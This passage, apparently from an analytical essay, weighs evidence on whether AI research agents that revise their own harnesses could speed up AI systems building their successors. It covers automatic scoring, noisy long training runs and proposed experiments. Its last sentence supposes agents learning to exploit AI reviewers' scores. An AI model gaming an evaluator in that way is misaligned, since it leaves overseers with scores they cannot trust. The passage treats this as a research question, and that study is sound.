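The argument against this view is that much of the improvement in the harness experiments came from using easily obtained automatic scores to reject poor changes. The successes closer to real research also had an automatic measure: the timer for the training code, the leaderboard in the NVIDIA competition and the measured gap between the weak and strong models. In the shadow evaluation, similar agents could do the engineering but could not tell when a question was answered or an approach had failed. Fitting a harness to scored tasks would not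 obviously improve that judgement.

Luck is harder to average out when experiments are long. Shi and colleagues note that repeating an experiment takes little compute when the model is small, whereas every repeat with a 30-billion-weight model is a full training run. An AI system trying to build a better model would therefore get few results to learn from, and each would be noisy.

Building a successor may not depend on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at frontier companies is open-ended and how much is raising well-defined scores. If nearly all of it is raising scores, agents could greatly speed up the development of new models without being able to write a good paper.

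The most direct test would compare two groups of agents with the same base model, computing budget and training task. One group would use a standard research harness and the other a harness that agents had revised on different tasks. If the second group repeatedly trained better models, and those models then did better research in the next round, that would be strong evidence that the small loops, in which agents revise their own tools, contribute to the large one, in which AI systems build their successors. The gains would also have to hold up in full-sized training. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) includes a small check of this, comparing how much an agent speeds up a single piece of training code with how much time the new code saves in a complete training loop. The same conclusion would gain support if the estimate from Cunningham and colleagues' model rose past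 15% when based on measured productivity instead of engineers' impressions.

The other side would gain support if revised harnesses kept raising scores on automatically graded tasks while experts kept rejecting the agents' answers to open questions. Much also depends on whether AI reviewers can score open-ended research. The reviewers in the shadow evaluation found real faults, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one. Researchers could test this by giving AI reviewers a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers, unlabelled. If the reviewers ranked the papers much as experts do, agents would have a usable score for open-ended research, at least until the agents learned to exploit it.
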